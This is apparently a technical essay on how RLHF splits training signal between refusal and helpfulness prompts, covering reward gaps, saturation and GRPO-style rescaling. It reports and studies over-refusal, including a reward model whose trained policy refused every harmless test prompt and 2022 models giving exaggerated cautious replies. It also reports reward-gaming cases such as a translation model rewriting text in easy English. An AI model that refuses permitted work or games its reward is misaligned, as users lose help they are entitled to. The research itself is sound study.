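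Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released a larger dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with separate and combined judgments on the same answer pairs. People and a language model annotated it jointly, which the team says made the labels more consistent. More consistent labels can also change the gaps. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from *BeaverTails*, and cites earlier findings that language models disagree less on safety than people do. A single language model that always makes the same choice counts as unanimous, so replacing human annotators with one would probably widen the gaps even if its choices always matched the human majority.

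### Measured scores on different prompts

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of reward gaps on harmful and ordinary requests, using only answers from the model being trained. Published distributions of such gaps are hard to find. Bai and colleagues plot scores separately for helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, but these are scores of single answers, not gaps between answers, and scores on different prompts aren't comparable.

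Mu and colleagues come closer to measuring the reward spread that a model encounters in training. For each prompt, they subtract the score of an ideal answer from the scores of three worse ones, and they plot the results separately for prompts that call for refusal and prompts that call for compliance. However, they had a language model write the answers with specific faults. A model in training might rarely write such answers, so the plots can't show the spread it would encounter.

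*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored 1,024 of a model's own answers to each of nine mathematics problems. The scores for each problem formed two clusters. The paper tentatively attributes this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. The paper didn't test harmful requests, but if their scores also form two clusters, one for refusals and one for compliant answers, the distance between the clusters would largely determine the reward spread.

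### Gaps that point the wrong way

The mix of comparisons a reward model trains on can even reverse a gap, so that the model scores the worse answer higher. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind.

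Accuracy below one half means that most of the gaps have the wrong sign, and a negative Δ reverses the direction of the gradient. If a reward model had learned only from helpfulness comparisons, harmful prompts could therefore have a large gradient share, all of it making the language model more compliant. The gradient share wouldn't show this because it measures only magnitudes.

A second experiment kept all the data but multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by up to 10. At the highest weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). The team suggests that large reward models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can score answers differently on each.

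### No gap between refusing and complying

OpenAI documented two cases in which a reward model failed to score answers differently when training needed it to. In the first, Mu and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no harmful requests in the data. They then tested it on requests that called for a firm refusal. Each request came with four answers: a perfect refusal, two bad refusals (which could be judgmental or make no sense in context), and an answer with the disallowed content. The reward model's scores for the three kinds of answer overlapped.

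When Δ is about zero, adding safety prompts to the batch doesn't teach refusal. Their share of the gradient may still be well above zero, because the reward model can score some answers higher than others for their length or style. The safety prompts would then take up places in the batch and change the model being trained without making it refuse more.

This result differs from that of Bai and colleagues. Their reward model, trained on helpfulness data alone, scored harmful answers higher than safe ones instead of scoring both about equally. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the two teams used different comparisons and different test answers. Helpfulness training can even make a model somewhat safer than it was after supervised fine-tuning, as Mu and colleagues found when they trained one with the helpful-only reward and no harmful requests. They suspect that the data encouraged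 politeness, which may go along with safety. But on harmful prompts from real users, between 14% and 31% of the model's answers still contained unsafe content, depending on the automatic judge used.

Mu and colleagues supplied the missing gap with a rule-based reward, an extra term that scores refusals and disallowed content explicitly.

### No gap between refusing and helping

The second case came from the same team's attempt to add human safety data. Annotators who knew OpenAI's policies collected four answers to each safety-related prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. Some prompts called for a refusal, while others were harmless and called for compliance. This data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set, and the rest was helpfulness comparisons.

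The team trained a reward model on the combined data and used it in reinforcement learning. The resulting model refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set and achieved a perfect safety score.

The cause was a shortage of badly rated refusals. The team had asked annotators for diverse answers but hadn't said how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal, and only a third did. Nearly every prompt that called for a refusal had a highly rated one, so highly rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one. A reward model that detected only whether an answer was a refusal would do well on such data by favouring refusals on every prompt. It would score them log 3, or about 1.1, above other answers. The real reward model wasn't quite that crude, but on harmless prompts it scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

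The safety set, though only 1% of the data, likely had so much influence because the other 99% contained few refusals. A comparison between two helpful answers gives no evidence about how either compares with a refusal, so the safety set probably held most of that evidence.

During reinforcement learning, the harmful prompts pushed the model toward refusing, and the harmless ones did little to counter this. In the batch with 10% safety prompts, reducing the gap on helpfulness prompts from 0.75 to 0 raises the safety share from 31% to 100%. Refusal then spreads to harmless requests, where it barely lowers the reward. Adding more harmless prompts to the batch wouldn't have helped much, since each has almost no effect on whether the model learns to refuse or help. Bai and colleagues could reduce evasiveness by adding helpfulness prompts, presumably because their reward model still scored evasive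 answers clearly below helpful ones.

Mu and colleagues fixed the comparisons instead. For every harmless prompt in the safety data, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50, then retrained the reward model. The model trained with it no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation, it produced no disallowed content but still refused about 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for the model trained only for helpfulness.

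The team discovered the problem only after the reinforcement learning run. A developer could look for it earlier by having the reward model score a refusal and a helpful answer to each of a few hundred harmless prompts. The check has to measure how far apart the two scores are as well as which is higher, because training would do very little to reduce refusals if the helpful answer scored only 0.01 higher.

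## What happens to the balance once the model has learned to refuse?

In the batch with 10% safety prompts, those prompts supply 31% of the gradient when the model refuses half of the harmful requests. Suppose it learns to refuse 99% of them but still gives the direct answer to only half of the ordinary requests. The number of prompts and the reward gaps stay the same, but p(1 − p) on the safety prompts falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, which reduces their share of the gradient to less than 2%.

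| Harmful requests refused | Contribution of safety prompts | Gradient share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.027 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.027 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.003 | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0003 | 0.2% |

Safety prompts contribute the same share of the gradient whether the model refuses 1% or 99% of harmful requests, so a developer who measured only that share couldn't tell the two cases apart. At 99%, the model has little left to learn about refusing (saturation), while at 1% it has almost everything left to learn but rarely writes a refusal that training could reinforce (a cold start).

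The share falls because the model has made less progress on the helpfulness prompts. If it also gave the direct answer to 99% of ordinary requests, the share would return to 31%. In the earlier calculation about stopping early, the model learned the helpfulness prompts faster, but there they all shared a single logit. Real ordinary requests have less in common, and learning to explain hurricanes does little to help the model write a cake recipe. A one-sentence refusal fits almost any harmful request, so refusal will plausibly saturate first.

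### Slow learning at both ends

If the safety prompts have their own logit z and there is no KL penalty, z rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Adding up the time for each small rise, the time to get from z = 0 to a given z is proportional to

2z + e^z − e^(−z).

Going from 50% refusals to 99% therefore takes about eight times as long as going from 50% to 90%. By symmetry, a model takes as long to go from 1% to 50% as from 50% to 99%, and it spends 88% of that time getting from 1% to 10%.

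Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general bound for models that write any number of different answers. With rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gradient for one prompt satisfies

length of gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (reward spread)^(2/3),

where L is the maximum length of an answer and γ measures how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores for the next token. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound.

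The bound is an upper limit, and the actual gradient can shrink much faster. In the two-answer example, the spread on a safety prompt is Δ·√(p(1 − p)), which falls from 1.5 to 0.3 as refusal rises from 50% to 99%. Over that range, the bound falls to about a third of its earlier value, while the gradient falls to a twenty-fifth.

A similar bound holds for PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't remove the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

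### Is it just bad luck in sampling?

Razin and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning fails on such prompts only because the model never happens to write the right answer. They trained small classifiers with so few possible labels that the program could compute the exact gradient without sampling answers. They first taught each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then, on some examples, they rewarded only a label that the classifier had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. Teaching a model trained only for helpfulness to refuse is a similar reversal of learned behaviour.

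On real text from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. The usual adjustments, which were higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied answers, all gave lower rewards. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave 0.54. When the supervised stage used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the final reward was still 96% of what the full stage achieved.

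For a simplified linear model, the team proved that reinforcement learning's training time grows at least as fast as one over the squared spread, while supervised learning's grows only with the logarithm of one over the spread. Similarly, in the two-answer example, starting from 0.1% refusals instead of 1% makes reinforcement learning take about nine times as long to reach 50%, but supervised learning only about 1.4 times as long.

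The language models in these experiments were small (GPT-2 and T5-base), and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Razin and colleagues filled much of this gap in their 2025 paper on reward models, which ran RLHF experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also proved that the same reward model can produce a large spread of rewards for one language model and a small spread for another. A model that has learned to refuse counts as a different language model for this purpose, so a reward model that worked well for training refusal at the start may have almost no training effect later.

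Measured gradients don't always shrink when learning slows. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, simple arithmetic improved the least of three mathematics tasks in the second half of training, but still had by far the largest gradients. The training program had rescaled the advantages, a step the two-answer calculation doesn't include. Within each task, gradients did shrink as rewards rose.

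### Why a small gradient doesn't mean forgetting

A safety share of 2% doesn't necessarily mean that helpfulness training will soon wear refusal away, because the safety gradient grows again as the model refuses less often. If the model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 90%, the contribution of the safety prompts rises ninefold.

Suppose the helpfulness prompts push the refusal logit down with a constant strength of 0.01, and the safety prompts push it up with a strength of 0.3 · p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. The two balance when the model refuses 96.5% of harmful requests, and the refusal rate returns to this level after small disturbances. Doubling the number of safety prompts raises the balance point to 98.3%.

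The pushes also balance at a refusal rate of 3.5%, but this point is unstable. A model that starts above it climbs to 96.5%, and one that starts below it stops refusing, even though the reward favours refusal equally strongly in both cases. If the downward push exceeds 0.075, the most that the safety prompts can supply, the pushes never balance and the model stops refusing wherever it starts.

This calculation suggests a saturated model can keep refusing with very little gradient, as long as the training mixture still contains harmful requests. It doesn't explain why a model would become too cautious.

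### The exaggerated replies of 2022

Bai and colleagues trained the models that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure at an early stage of the work they published in 2022. To diagnose the problem, they tracked a 52-billion-parameter model's scores during training, separately for held-out helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts, and compared them with the scores of the answers in the human comparison data.

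The model's score ended up in the upper tail of the scores in the data on red-teaming prompts, but stayed well within the usual range on helpfulness prompts. The team based its diagnosis of over-optimised harmlessness on these scores. They expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

The comparison never sets the score of a refusal against the score of a recipe, which makes it fairer than it might seem. But the red-teaming data sets a low standard, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. Later exchanges therefore contain many bad answers, and even a plain refusal may score near the top. So the upper tail shows that the model had gone beyond its data, but it doesn't by itself show that the model had become too cautious, for which the exaggerated replies are better evidence.

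*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that newer methods, which use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about a user's intent, still only partially reduce over-refusal.

### Where the extra caution could come from

If the safety gradient shrinks once the model refuses, harmlessness should level off by itself. Bai and colleagues partly explained why it would get ahead of helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, they suggested, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests. Lu and colleagues cite supervised experiments that support this. When refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, that was often enough to make the model answer about 95% of harmful prompts safely. But this doesn't explain why the caution would extend to harmless questions, or why it would last.

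The damage may happen early. While the model is still learning to refuse, safety prompts have a large share of the gradient, and part of each change spreads to similar harmless prompts. Suppose the refusal logit for one of these harmless prompts rises 60% as much as the logit for harmful requests. As refusal of harmful requests goes from 50% to 99%, refusal of the harmless prompt goes from 5% to about 45%. Half of this shift in the logit happens in the first 13% of the time it takes. The small safety share later in the run doesn't show whether these earlier changes occurred.

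Helpfulness prompts should then correct the mistake, but it's uncertain whether they can. If the model refuses some harmless question 99% of the time, it rarely samples the helpful answer, and the gradient toward that answer is only a twenty-fifth of what it would be at 50%. The possibility that a model could get stuck this way is inferred from the formula, and Bai and colleagues didn't measure it.

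The closest evidence on whether early safety training lasts is from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, who trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness. He compared them with models trained only for safety and models trained only for helpfulness:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

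By this measure, 84% of the safety gain survived. But the tasks involved using simulated tools, and safety mostly meant checking before taking risky actions, not refusing. Plaut also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. In the second stage, DPO discouraged the model from moving away from its safety-trained version, which probably helped safety persist. Studies of chat models, which Plaut also cites, have repeatedly found that later fine-tuning weakens refusal, sometimes even when the new data is harmless.

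The reward may also keep rising after the model has learned to refuse. The two-answer example treats all refusals as one answer, but a real model can refuse politely, curtly or with a phone number. Suppose it writes two kinds of refusal equally often, and the reward model scores one 0.5 higher than the other. This adds about 0.012 to the contribution of the safety prompts, four times what remains from the contrast between refusing and complying. Their share rises from under 2% to about 8%. The extra gradient pushes the model toward whichever style of refusal scores highest, but doesn't make it refuse harmful requests more often.

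A weak KL penalty would do little to stop this. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in their main training setup and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. For a fully flexible model, a reward gap of 0.1 between two refusals would eventually shift the log-odds between them by 0.1/0.001 = 100, so the model would almost always write the preferred one. This could explain why so many of the models gave the same reply, although Bai and colleagues didn't make this argument, and the early models may have used other settings.

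High scores are also less trustworthy. The same team split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used for reinforcement learning gave clearly higher scores. Some of the later gains were therefore specific to that reward model. The experiment didn't separate harmful from ordinary prompts, so applying it to exaggerated refusals is again an inference.

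Spreading alone could also produce lasting over-refusal where the reward model scores refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts about equally, as OpenAI found. Xue and colleagues looked for signs of spreading in models' internal activations, and found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to harmless phrases from harmful training prompts than the harmless requests it answered were. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues trained a model to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently. After safety training, the model refused fewer look-alikes while keeping most of the safety benefit. These results make spreading the best-supported of these explanations for over-refusal in general, though both experiments used supervised fine-tuning. For the 2022 models, nobody has published the scores that would show whether the gap between refusals and helpful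 answers was missing on mildly sensitive questions.

Bai and colleagues emphasized the role of the data, which lacked sophisticated replies to harmful requests. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that could talk users out of such requests. The team considered collecting more harmlessness data of the same kind, but this would help little if a bare refusal counts as the least harmful answer. They planned instead to have crowdworkers choose the best answer.

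Training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts only partly solved the problem, which fits a mixture of these causes. In the example, raising that fraction from 90% to 95% lowers the initial safety share from 31% to 17%, so less caution spreads early on and more gradient is available to correct it. But a model can't learn to act like a hostage negotiator from helpfulness prompts such as questions about hurricanes, however many it trains on.

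### Replacing solved safety prompts

Developers can also counter saturation by changing the safety prompts, as Dai and colleagues did between their three rounds of training. They sorted prompts into those unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled ("solved"), safety prompts that it didn't, and new ones from red-teaming. Most of the original safety prompts became solved as training went on. To keep the mixture balanced, from the second round researchers attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original set had missed.

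The formula shows why adding new prompts works better than repeating old ones. A new prompt that the model refuses half the time contributes about 25 times as much gradient as one it refuses 99% of the time. In the example, replacing a fifth of the solved safety prompts with these new ones raises the safety share from under 2% to about 9%, though safety prompts still make up 10% of the batch.

Dai and colleagues avoided the cold start by starting from Alpaca-7B, which they chose partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. By then the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness while improving its helpfulness. The team credits this to their method of adjusting the weight on safety, so the result doesn't isolate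 the effect of the new prompts.

A developer replenishing the safety prompts would want to keep some of the solved ones, because nothing else in the batch would directly counter a loss of refusal on them. The new prompts are also likely to be less obviously harmful than the old ones, so they could be closer to harmless requests and make refusal spread more to those requests. Gradient size is not a reliable guide to which prompts to add. *Imbalanced Gradients* found that sampling tasks with larger gradients more often usually lowered average accuracy slightly.

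### A ceiling on helpful answers to harmful requests

New red-teaming prompts restore the contrast between refusing and complying but don't necessarily give the model a better option than refusing. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that purely harmful prompts themselves limit the model.

In one experiment, a model wrote 16, 32 or 64 answers to each of a set of harmful and ordinary prompts. A language model rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate safety classifier labelled it safe or unsafe. On the harmful prompts, over 30% of the answers received the lowest helpfulness score. Helpfulness scores varied little, and writing more answers didn't raise the best scores.

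The team then used the answers to train a Llama 3 model with DPO. For each prompt, they paired the safe answer that a reward model scored highest with the unsafe answer it scored lowest. When they trained on harmful and ordinary prompts together, over 99% of the model's answers to harmful test prompts were harmless. Its answers to ordinary requests won 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons with 16 samples per prompt and 54.3% with 64. The starting model scored 50%, and a model trained only for helpfulness scored 68.3%.

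The rating method may account for part of the ceiling. The team told the language model judging helpfulness to ignore safety and to give a 1 to answers that provide no useful information. A bare refusal of a bomb request would probably get a 1 even if refusing was right, while working instructions could get a 5. A low score on a harmful prompt may therefore mean only that the answer was a refusal. Drawing more answers from an unchanged model also shouldn't change the expected proportion of each score, so the stable proportions are weak evidence of a ceiling. The lack of better answers in the larger samples is stronger evidence.

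To fix this, the team combined harmful prompts with ordinary ones. For example, a user might ask for help with a spreadsheet and, in passing, for something dangerous. A good answer helps with the spreadsheet and refuses the dangerous request. A language model wrote four versions of each combined prompt, and the model in training answered each version eight times. The team discarded saturated versions, for which all eight answers were safe, and cold-start versions, for which all eight were unsafe. From the remaining versions of each prompt, they kept the one with the largest reward difference between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one.

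In a comparison using a different set of helpfulness data, they replaced the purely harmful training prompts with 5,856 of these combined prompts. The resulting model gave harmless answers to 96.5% of harmful test prompts and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for ordinary DPO on the original mixture. The combined prompts seem to have helped on both measures, but the team also changed how it selected the answers, which may explain some of the improvement. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely.

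Plaut's results suggest that having good answers available isn't always enough to make a model both safe and helpful. His training data included behaviour that scored highly on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options. Models trained on both goals at once still traded one for the other, falling on the same downward trend line as the other models. His tasks differ too much from chat to refute Huang and colleagues. However, the combined prompts have yet to be tested in reinforcement learning, where the model has to find the partial answer itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) changes the reward instead of the prompts, so that safe answers earn more when they are helpful.

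## Does rescaling the reward even out the shares?

Most RLHF programs rescale the rewards or the advantages before updating the model, mainly to keep training stable. Whether this also makes the gradient shares more equal depends on which answers the program uses to calculate the scale.

### One standard deviation for the whole batch

PPO implementations commonly normalize advantages across all the answers in a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. The paper also reports that training went much the same with and without rescaled rewards. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents an optional step that normalizes the rewards in the same way and then adds the mean back.

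In the batch with 10% safety prompts, the two possible answers to a safety prompt have advantages of 1.5 and −1.5, and the two possible answers to a helpfulness prompt have advantages of 0.375 and −0.375. The standard deviation of the whole batch is about 0.59. Dividing by it raises the safety contribution from 0.075 to 0.126 and the helpfulness contribution from 0.169 to 0.285. The safety share is still 31%, because the program divides both contributions by the same number.

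This holds only for large batches. Suppose the program calculates the standard deviation from eight answers, each to a different prompt. A minibatch that includes a safety prompt has a larger standard deviation than one without, so the program shrinks its advantages more. On average, this lowers the safety share to about 23%. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which proposes batch-wide normalisation for RLHF, notes that the mean and standard deviation become nearly constant in batches of about 1,000 or more, so the effect should disappear at that size.

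Batch-wide rescaling can still change how strongly the KL penalty restrains the model. Dividing the rewards by 0.59 before subtracting the penalty makes every reward gap 1.7 times as wide, which has the same effect on the endpoint as multiplying β by 0.59. The gap on safety prompts is still four times the gap on helpfulness prompts. Subtracting the penalty before rescaling, as REINFORCE++ does, leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged.

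Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 are an early example of rescaling the reward before applying the KL penalty. Their reward models gave scores between 0 and 1. The training program converted each score back to log odds, which restores differences that the 0-to-1 scale compresses near its ends. It then whitened the results by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Whitening keeps the reward on a steady scale relative to the penalty, but doesn't change the size of one prompt's gap relative to another's.

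### Each prompt's own standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean replaces the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

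With two possible answers and a large group, the standard deviation is Δ·√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient by it gives

Δ·p(1 − p) / (Δ·√(p(1 − p))) = √(p(1 − p)).

Rescaling cancels the reward gap. When p is 0.5 on every prompt, each prompt contributes 0.5, so the safety prompts supply 10% of the gradient, the same as their fraction of the batch. If the model refuses 99% of harmful requests and p stays at 0.5 on the helpfulness prompts, each safety prompt contributes about 0.1 and the safety prompts' share falls to about 2%.

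GRPO therefore removes any imbalance caused by how long the reward model trained or how strongly its developers regularised it. It also removes differences that reflect how much people agree, so a pair of answers on which 95% of people agree counts no more than a pair on which 68% agree.

The 2% figure assumes very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact gradient for a group of G answers of which k are good. It is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the good and bad answers, multiplied by

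√(k(G − k)) / G.

The calculation assumes rewards of 0 and 1, but any other two values give the same result because rescaling cancels the gap between them. In a group of eight answers, the factor is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0 if all eight get the same reward. When the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, about 92% of groups contain eight refusals and contribute nothing. Averaged over all groups, the safety share is about 0.6%, lower than the 1.7% without rescaling.

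GRPO narrows the difference in effect between evenly split groups and almost decided ones, but evenly split groups still have more effect. This is compatible with the common warning that GRPO gives too much weight to prompts that are almost decided. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that a 7–1 group has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. The lone compliant answer in such a group gets −2.65 and each refusal gets 0.38, while every answer in a 4–4 group gets 1 or −1. But the average size of the advantages is 0.66 in the 7–1 group and 1 in the 4–4 group. In the example, the narrowing isn't enough to make up for safety prompts losing their wider reward gap.

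GRPO also changes where training would end up. It usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term, which the division doesn't affect. When the model nearly always gives the better answer, most of the groups that aren't unanimous contain exactly one worse answer, and the average gradient on the logit is about √(G − 1)·(1 − p). The penalty pulls back with a strength of about β(1 − p)(z − z_ref). For a fully flexible policy, the two balance at

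z* ≈ z_ref + √(G − 1)/β.

The second term was Δ/β without the division, but it now depends on the number of answers per group instead of the reward gap Δ. With β = 0.5 and groups of eight, the model would end up giving the better answer to about 99.5% of both safety and helpfulness prompts, compared with 99.8% of safety prompts and 82% of helpfulness prompts without the division. A developer who relies on a narrow reward gap to keep the model flexible on questions that divide people would lose that flexibility with GRPO.

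### Subtracting only the mean

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by each question's own standard deviation biases training toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide. The average gradient is then Δ·p(1 − p), multiplied by (G − 1)/G because each answer's own reward is part of the mean. The factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every prompt, so the safety share goes back to 31% when the model refuses half of the harmful requests.

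*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights each question by p(1 − p), and calls this a difficulty bias too. Maximising the average reward produces exactly this weighting, so Dr. GRPO adds no further weighting of its own. But a developer who wants equal progress on every prompt could reasonably call it a bias.

Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, using starting success rates from real mathematics problems. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Each prompt had its own logit, so training on one prompt did not affect the others, and every reward gap was 1. The result could be reversed for safety prompts with a wider gap. If a model trained only for helpfulness refuses 1% of harmful requests, the safety share in the example is 1.7% with Dr. GRPO and 0.6% with GRPO in groups of eight.

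Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer. That division weakens the push per token as answers get longer, whether the answer is being rewarded or penalised. On a harmful request, it would strongly reinforce each token of a one-sentence refusal but only weakly penalise each token of a long set of harmful instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all the popular open-source PPO programs they examined, although it isn't part of the PPO formula.

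### Discarding unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's division but discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 16 answers per prompt. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50.

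Discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward doesn't change the average gradient shares. Those groups contribute nothing to the gradient, and refilling the batch from the same pool of prompts increases every kind of prompt's contribution by the same factor. Discarding them does change the make-up of the batch. With eight responses per group and a 99% refusal rate on safety prompts, safety prompts fall from 10% of the prompts drawn to less than 1% of those kept.

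A developer could instead reserve 10% of the final batch for safety prompts. That keeps the safety share at about 7%, but the program has to draw about 13 safety prompts for each one it keeps. The table compares the methods when the model still gives the direct answer to half of the ordinary requests.

| Safety share when the model refuses | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling, or one standard deviation for a large batch | 31% | 14% | 1.7% |
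| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 31% | 14% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10% | 6% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Discarding as in DAPO, groups of 8 | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Same, with 10% of places reserved for safety | 10% | 8% | 7% |

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for concentrating training on prompts of medium difficulty, because very hard and nearly solved prompts mostly drop out. For refusal, losing the very hard prompts is a bigger problem than losing the nearly solved ones. If the model starts to comply with a nearly solved prompt, that prompt's groups become mixed again and the program stops discarding them. But discarding very hard prompts does nothing about the cold start, so Reinforce-Ada draws more answers to them instead.

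### Scores that are never identical

DAPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so identical rewards were common. A reward model trained on human comparisons almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score. Eight refusals of the same request will have slightly different scores, and GRPO divides those differences by their small standard deviation.

Suppose the model refuses every harmful request, in two styles equally often, and the reward model scores one style 0.01 higher. Without rescaling, the safety prompts would supply about 0.1% of the gradient. With GRPO, they would supply 10%, as much as when the model refused only half of the requests, and all of it would push the model toward the higher-scoring style. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this noticeably reduces the safety share only if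 the constant isn't much smaller than the differences between the scores. A developer who saw the 10% share could wrongly conclude that the model was still learning when to refuse.

The same magnification could help where a reward model barely separates refusals from helpful answers to harmless requests, as in the OpenAI run whose final model refused every harmless test prompt. If the answers differed only in whether they refused, GRPO would turn even a tiny reward gap into a full-sized push toward whichever scored higher, helping or refusing. In practice, the helpful answers would also differ in quality, and if those differences affected the reward more than refusal did, they would determine most of the advantage.

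### Several rewards for the same answer

Some developers score each answer with several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, and add them up. If they normalise only the sum, the reward that varies most within the group largely determines the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that for uncorrelated rewards in a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

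σ_i / σ,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the sum. In one simulation, two rewards have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The correlations work out at 0.20 and 0.98, so training would mostly ignore the less variable reward.

The team saw a similar failure in translation from English to Japanese, where they rewarded both accuracy and readability. GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the text in easy English instead of translating it. Their fix, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage. Training with MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, and a language-model judge preferred the resulting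 translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA propose nearly the same fix in *GDPO* (2026), but for a different reason, which is that GRPO can assign the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and two rewards each give 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other 1, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better answer now satisfies both rewards. Normalising the rewards separately changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch, so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, describes the same method but uses it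 because high-variance rewards would otherwise dominate.

The NVIDIA team trained small models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the format in 81% of test cases after GDPO and 76% after GRPO. The model never learned the format when the team subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, possibly because the responses in many groups differed only in format and GRPO's division enlarged those small differences. Dropping the division can therefore make a reward with a narrow range harder to learn, even though GRPO normalises only the sum of the rewards.

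Separate normalisation could cause a different problem on harmful requests. Suppose the model either refuses or complies, the safety reward is 3 points higher for refusing, and the helpfulness reward is 0.75 points higher for complying. Adding the raw rewards puts refusal 2.25 points ahead. If each reward is normalised first, their advantages are equal and opposite for every answer and cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, however large the gap in the safety reward. Real answers vary in more ways, so the cancellation wouldn't be complete, but a developer would still need to give safety a larger weight on such prompts.

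Changing the weights on rewards may not work as expected either. The NVIDIA team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for the right answer and one for staying within the limit. The model learned to keep answers short much more easily than to get them right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate of overlong answers to AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised the rate. If refusing is likewise much easier to learn than giving a good answer, a small cut in the weight on safety might do little to reduce over-refusal.

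### Equal advantages, unequal gradients

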